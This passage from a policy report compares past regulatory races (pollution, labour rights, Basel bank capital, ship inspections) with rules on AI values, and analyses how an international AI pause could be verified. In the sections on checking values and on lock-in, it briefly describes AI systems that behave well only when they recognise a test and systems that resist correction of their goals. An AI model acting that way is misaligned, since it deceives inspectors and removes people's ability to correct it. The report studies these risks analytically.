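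The evidence mostly fits that description. *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?* (2016), an OECD paper, uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to test whether differences in environmental policy explain some of the remaining variation. In data from the 1990s and 2000s, stricter policy had no significant effect on a country's total trade in manufactured goods. It did reduce exports from dirty industries and increase exports from cleaner ones, but by notably less than cutting trade barriers would. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of many studies. They find some short-run losses of trade, jobs and industrial plants, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but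 these losses are small compared with general trends in production.

Pollution control typically costs manufacturers around 1 percent of sales or less. Wages, transport, skilled workers and nearness to customers matter far more to where they locate, and a company that has already built a steelworks can't easily move it.

Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, think small costs only partly explain weak findings. A small cost should still have some effect, yet some researchers had found none, and a few had found that industries with high pollution costs exported more. Levinson and Taylor suspected faulty measurement. For example, if an industry's dirtiest factories close or move abroad, the average cost of pollution control among the rest falls, so regulation appears to cost little where it has driven away the most business. They allowed for such problems in a study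 of 130 American industries' trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. For an average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade.

The same error could affect estimates of what a values rule costs. If companies that depend on flattery leave a market that bans it, a survey of the remaining companies will find that the ban costs them very little.

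Dechezleprêtre and Sato also find that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but that the benefits don't appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. This weakens the part of Abiri's case against deregulation that relies on environmental research. A government can still reasonably accept those costs, since it adopted the rules to protect people's health.

### Labour standards on paper and in practice

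Research on pollution is mainly about whether businesses move. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) instead study whether governments copy one another, using data on 135 countries over 17 years. Their 2011 working paper describes the method in detail for a sample of 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. Their measure of labour rights covers 37 kinds of violation, such as bans on strikes or on joining a union. Higher scores mean better protection, and the average country in the sample scored 25.7, compared with as much as 76.5 in rich countries.

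In simplified form, they estimated

*Rᵢ* = *ρ* × (weighted average of other countries' *R*) + other influences

where *Rᵢ* is a country's score and larger economies count for more in the average. If *ρ* is zero, countries ignore one another. Davies and Vadlamannati estimated it at 0.41, so that when every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere, of 2.4 points, lowered a country's score by about 1 point, or 3.8 percent.

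An estimate below 1 implies a race that slows down. Suppose a common pressure lowers every country's score by one point. Each country then responds to the others by cutting its score by a further 0.41 points, then by 0.41 × 0.41, and so on. The total decline is 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points, if we ignore effects that carry over from one year to the next. Competition makes the original decline about 70% larger, but it doesn't push standards all the way to the bottom.

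Davies and Vadlamannati also scored laws and enforcement separately. With the same weights, a typical decline in enforcement elsewhere reduced a country's own enforcement by about 3 percent, while laws did not respond significantly. Laws did respond under two other weightings, but less than enforcement did. Countries that had ratified the main international conventions on unions had better laws and worse enforcement. This fits the idea that governments adopt laws to satisfy foreign critics and then let employers ignore those laws, although unions may also report more violations where the law gives them more rights.

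Countries whose standards were already low responded most strongly. A typical decline elsewhere lowered their enforcement by 4.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in countries with higher standards. If rules on AI values follow the same pattern, competition will do the most damage where officials were already barely enforcing them.

The result isn't secure, because Davies and Vadlamannati assumed that any shared decline followed a steady trend. When they instead allowed for separate influences in each year, the estimate for the combined score changed from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries did the opposite of their rivals. They attribute this to the average leaving out the country's own score, so that within any one year a country with strong protections automatically faces a weaker average than its neighbours do. Their explanation is reasonable, but the finding then depends on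 a steady trend correctly describing everything else that was happening to labour rights.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, found no evidence of one in data on most of the world's countries over nearly three decades. They looked at countries whose companies export similar products, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati were mainly interested in competition for foreign investment. Both could be right if governments weaken enforcement to attract new factories but not to help existing exporters. If so, a government may be more willing to relax a values rule to attract a new AI laboratory than to help the companies it already has.

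### Banks and the Basel accords

Bank regulators have tried to prevent a race by agreeing on common standards. A bank that relies more on borrowing and less on its shareholders' money, or *capital*, can earn higher returns in good years but fails more easily in bad ones. A country that requires its banks to have more capital therefore makes them safer but puts them at a disadvantage to foreign banks.

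In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard for bank capital, and other countries feared that the two would apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London. A year later the main financial powers adopted the first Basel accord, which required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, adjusted for risk. The Basel Committee, which drafts these standards, cannot compel anyone to follow them. Each member writes its own law, and the committee publishes reviews of how well each has followed the standards.

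The members tightened the standards after the financial crisis of 2008 and agreed in 2017 on the last major part, which includes new rules on how much capital a bank needs against trading losses. The European Union planned to apply the trading rules from January 2025, but postponed them for a year when American regulators seemed likely to miss their own date of July 2025. The commissioner responsible said "it's down to a level playing field", according to Banking Exchange. PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays New Banking Rules Until 2027* reports a second postponement, again because other jurisdictions were late. The Commission then decided on relief that would delay full application until the end of 2029, so that it could watch what the United States and Britain did, according to Sharecafe's *European Commission Delays Bank Capital Reforms*. EU governments or the European Parliament could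 still block that decision within six months, according to Retail Banker International.

Mondaq reports that Britain also delayed its rules to see what approach the United States would settle on. Most of the waiting has been for the United States, where the main obstacle was domestic. Banks fought the regulators' 2023 proposal, and on March 19, 2026, the regulators replaced it with three new proposals after what Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* calls "nearly three years of controversy".

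This resembles the case in which each country would keep a rule if the others did but doesn't want to keep it alone. If the United States adopted the trading rules, Europe and Britain would probably follow, even without a penalty for refusing. The delays also affect only part of the agreement. The EU applied nearly all the rest of the 2017 package in January 2025, and the older capital requirements stayed in force everywhere. Competition has so far done more to postpone new standards than to undo existing ones, which is discouraging for a government proposing a new values rule but more encouraging for one that already has a rule.

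### Ships and the ports they need

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country the vessel never visits. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Owners choose these *flags of convenience* for low taxes and the freedom to hire crews from anywhere, and some registries used to have very weak safety requirements. The country of registration is mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on a ship, so strict countries lost ships to lenient ones.

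In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European countries signed an agreement in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and they can ban a ship that repeatedly fails. They more often inspect ships registered under a flag with a poor record. Owners want to avoid the delays, so registries have a commercial reason to be stricter. Other regions set up similar systems.

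Inspectors under the Paris agreement detained about one ship in ten in the mid-1990s and about one in twenty-five in the early 2020s. Ships have probably become safer, though the method of selecting them for inspection also changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Flags of convenience remained popular, but some of the largest became respectable. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the agreement's list of flags with good records.

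Port inspection also lets a treaty cover ships from countries that haven't joined it. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, sets minimum conditions for crews and requires members to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than their own, so an owner can't avoid inspection by choosing a flag outside the treaty. Inspection restored only part of the standard, since owners can still choose a flag to save on tax and wages. It also works only if ships need the ports. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers, some under false flags, have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, and they avoid ports where inspectors might detain them.

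### Where a values rule stands

Four conditions account for much of the difference between the rules that lasted and those that weakened.

| Condition | Earlier races | A values rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility of what is regulated | Company charters move by paperwork, and Delaware weakened its law. Steelworks rarely move. | Users mostly stay where they are and developers can move. A downloaded model can go anywhere. |
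| Cost as a share of total cost | Pollution control costs around 1 percent of sales and has small effects. Tax takes a large share of profits, and rates fell sharply. | Training and filters can cost very little. A ban on conduct that earns money can cost much more. |
| Control of market access | Ports let strict countries impose standards on foreign ships. | Strong for public chatbots, weak for open-weight models, and absent for foreign armies. |
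| Visibility of breaches | An inspector can see a rusted hull. Governments can quietly stop enforcing labour laws. | Anyone can test a chatbot for flattery. Hidden goals and military systems are much harder to check. |

A ban on chatbots that flatter children meets every condition fairly well, except that it could be costly if flattery turns out to be very profitable. Violations of a rule about what an AI system ultimately pursues are harder to see, because a system might behave well whenever someone is testing it. Market access would also help less with such a rule if companies mainly used the system inside their own offices abroad.

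Unlike a factory or a ship, a model can be in many places at once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Steelworkers who lose their jobs when a plant moves abroad complain to their representatives, who may then weaken the rule that drove it away. No plant closes when residents start using an unregulated model on their own computers, so a legislature may feel less pressure to repeal a values rule than a pollution law, even as the rule governs less and less of what people use. The large data centres that train and serve the most powerful models are more like steelworks, since they need land, electricity and scarce chips, and a government can find them.

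The older races also had limited stakes. If Delaware lost all its incorporations, it would have to raise other taxes, but its security would not be at risk. Governments could accept the losses from pollution rules because those losses were modest and did not weaken them militarily. A values rule that slowed a country's AI industry might eventually affect its security even if the armed forces were exempt, because they would rely on that industry for models, engineers and chips. In that case, even a loss as small as those economists have measured for pollution might make a government abandon the rule.

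## Whether a worldwide agreement could be checked, and what it would risk

A country that fears falling behind could ask its rivals to accept the same rule. They would all need to detect a breach early enough to respond, and to trust whoever punished it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out the timing for two countries that agree to pause AI development. A pause limits only speed, but an agreement on values would face the same problems and several more.

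### Stopping alone and stopping together

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's discoveries, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, and then it moves ahead.

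A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely only if it keeps about 0.86 percent of its computing power on research that makes its models more capable. The shared rule that worked best for Gan's three competing labs allowed 0.06 percent. A country that imposed that rule on its own labs would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

A domestic safety rule can increase the danger. Gan puts the risk of a catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race. If only the leader caps the monthly risk its labs may run, the combined risk rises to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most late in the race, when AI systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with systems that are equally powerful but backed by less safety research.

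If both countries pause and continue their safety research, neither gains on the other. A 12-month joint pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish after the pause ends the danger from both, perhaps by defending everyone against the other's systems. A 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7 percent with this assumption, but only to 79 percent without it.

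### The critical window

Both countries gain from a joint pause, but each would gain more by advancing in secret. In Gan's example, the payoffs have the same structure as those in this report's first payoff table. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each.

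Inspections make cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts its programme, both race, and the cheat gets 1. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying yields 2.5, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of escaping detection falls to (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1), or 68 percent. Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time.

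Inspectors have to detect a secret programme before the cheating country catches up. If they would detect it at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they miss it for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). For that chance to fall to 68 percent, *mw* must be at least 0.383. Gan assumes that inspections cost each country 27*m*. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If a cheating country could catch up sooner, the inspections needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

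A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, which leaves plenty of time. But both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after a year of compliance needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The catch-up time falls below the critical window in month 18.9, and from then on the agreement no longer serves both countries.

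Gan varied the example to see what would move that date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
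| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |
| The leader expects 60 percent of control, not half | 2.9 |

Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises the value of keeping the agreement without changing the reward for cheating. Equal computing power hurts because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and would catch up in 4.4 months.

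The dates are not forecasts. Gan has no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, and the example uses milder risks than the 80 percent in the simulated race. With the simulated risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, and the follower would know it. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish first.

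The inspections also deter only a government that calculates as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Limiting its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as many inspections as either country would pay for.

Gan's general point, that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate, depends much less on these numbers. It is a serious problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, a treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the pause from becoming harder to police, but both countries would have to give up chips they want for ordinary customers.

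### Counting chips and checking values

Gan's inspectors look for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could check many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, but others would require major investment in equipment for monitoring data centres.

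An agreement on AI values can't be checked without a testable definition of those values. Inspectors can agree on what a chip is, but to check that a system "does not manipulate people", they would have to define test situations and decide which responses are acceptable in each. China has done this for political speech with question banks and pass marks. Those tests measure what a model says, which is only indirect evidence of what it pursues. A system that avoids manipulation may give the same answers as one that behaves well only because it recognises the test. To tell them apart, an inspector would need tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use, or a reliable way to read its goals from its internal activity.

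Even a perfect test covers only the copy the inspector examined. The owner could retrain the model the next day, and the Thomson experiment showed that developers can cheaply change a model's political outlook. The owner could also remove a filter or change the model's standing instructions without retraining it.

One partial solution is to record a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Data centres would then have to prove that the model they were running had the same fingerprint. Both countries would need to trust the hardware that produced the proof, and the fingerprint would have to cover the model's instructions and filters as well. Developers would also need a new inspection for every update, a heavy burden when they release new versions every few months.

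In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise depends on this kind of checking, and a rival that doubted the promise might attack first. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. If the government required such a clause by law, the clause would be a values rule.

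Patell and Guest think the clause could be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it, especially if official procedures made it hard to delete. A guarantee would be much harder to provide. Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply undo its refusal training. The United States would therefore have to show that nobody had altered its models since the test.

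A country would also have to show that it had no secret models, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power within its borders. An agreement on values therefore requires counting chips as well as testing models. And a model that refused to design a weapon might still make discoveries that people could use to build one.

A rival may not need complete proof. Patell and Guest point out that if it doubts that the United States could gain such overwhelming power, or would want to use it, modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. That argument helps less with a rule that costs its members money every year, because each will want to know whether the others are paying too.

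Gan's formula gives a rough limit on how much inspections could cost before an agreement became impossible to start. With the other inputs unchanged, the limit is about 1.7 times the original figure, and inspecting values would probably cost much more than that. But cheating on values may bring a smaller reward than secretly building a stronger system. If the reward were 2.6 instead of 3.2, the agreement could still start with inspections about ten times as expensive as in Gan's example. Checking is therefore a smaller obstacle for a ban on flattery, where cheating gains some customers, than for limits on military AI, where it might win a war.

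### Who would agree to it

Governments have recently let even familiar forms of verification lapse. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a gradual approach to AI that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asks each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen strictly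 in this order, and Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did.

Amodei wants the evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. This would help them check a model's values, because they could see which behaviour the developer rewards during training. But admitting Chinese inspectors, who could take American methods home, would be much riskier for the United States than admitting an American evaluator is for a company. Coe and Vaynman argue that the same conflict between openness and security is why arms control is rare.

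On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

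China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founding members, and describes the body as part of an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no inspections or penalties. The organisation might spread Chinese standards among its members, but it can't bind the United States.

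The two leading powers are still talking. Days after Trump's speech, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As with their countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, each government has its own reasons to accept this limit.

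IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Gan's results support starting early, because halving the cost of inspections can determine whether an agreement between near equals is possible.

A pause would also keep the two countries in their current order, which makes it more attractive to the leader. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts less than three months if the follower expects only 40 percent of control. A values rule that applied equally to both countries would do less to preserve the leader's position, so China might accept it more readily, but the two governments would still have to agree on the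 values.

### What an enforcer could make permanent

An authority able to inspect every data centre and compel every country to comply could enforce bad values as effectively as good ones. In 1800 the leading naval powers still permitted the slave trade. A world authority that reflected their views might have protected it, in which case Britain could not have banned it on its own in 1807.

Earlier rulers lost control because they died, their successors wanted something else, their officials disobeyed or their neighbours invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these limits. An institution could keep an exact record of its founders' values and, in cases the founders hadn't foreseen, consult preserved digital minds that understood what they had meant. AI officials could watch one another for changes in their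 goals. If the institution also had no serious military or economic rival, it could pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that this would be possible. Their argument assumes that people will learn to give AI systems lasting goals. Governments would need the same ability to make rules on AI values reliable, so improving that ability would make both good and bad rules easier to preserve.

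Patell and Guest run into this problem when they consider how a guarantee could survive from one generation of AI to the next. Each system might refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. They warn that people could use this technique to preserve badly chosen or malicious principles. It would also, by design, suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. If the first version of a rule contained a mistake, the systems enforcing it might resist attempts to correct it.

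The economist Robin Hanson objects to world government for a different reason in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018). In a divided world, when one power ruins itself through bad decisions, others take its place and resources. No other power could replace a world government. Even a small chance of a fatal mistake adds up over time. If the chance were, hypothetically, 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation under one government would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Hanson considers competition and selection a more robust protection.

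Competition eliminates values that put a society at a disadvantage, but it also eliminates disastrous governments, a benefit that people who fear value erosion can overlook. However, it protects civilisation only if one power can fail without destroying the others. A nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI system might leave nobody to take over.

Assadi and Carlsmith fear both unchecked competition and the power needed to stop it, but neither can calculate how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to reduce the danger from competition.

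Those who favour an enforcer can reply that unchecked competition may be just as hard to reverse. Extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake, and Assadi warns that competition may change people's values so that they no longer want to correct it. One country might also win the race outright and gain the power of a worldwide enforcer without having negotiated any limits. By contrast, countries that negotiate while they are still roughly equal can demand vetoes, amendment procedures and a narrow list of forbidden conduct.

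Most such safeguards weaken enforcement. A veto that stops an authority from abusing its power can also stop it from punishing cheating, and a right to leave lets a country escape the rule. An expiry date is a partial exception. In Gan's model, a follower has no reason to cheat near the end of a pause, because the leader will restart on schedule before the follower can catch up.

A fixed term suits a pause because the safety research countries do during it remains useful afterwards. A ban on manipulation, however, protects people only while it is in force, so its supporters would have to persuade every major power to renew it each time the term ended. Competition could end the ban at any of these renewals, but each would also be a chance to correct it.
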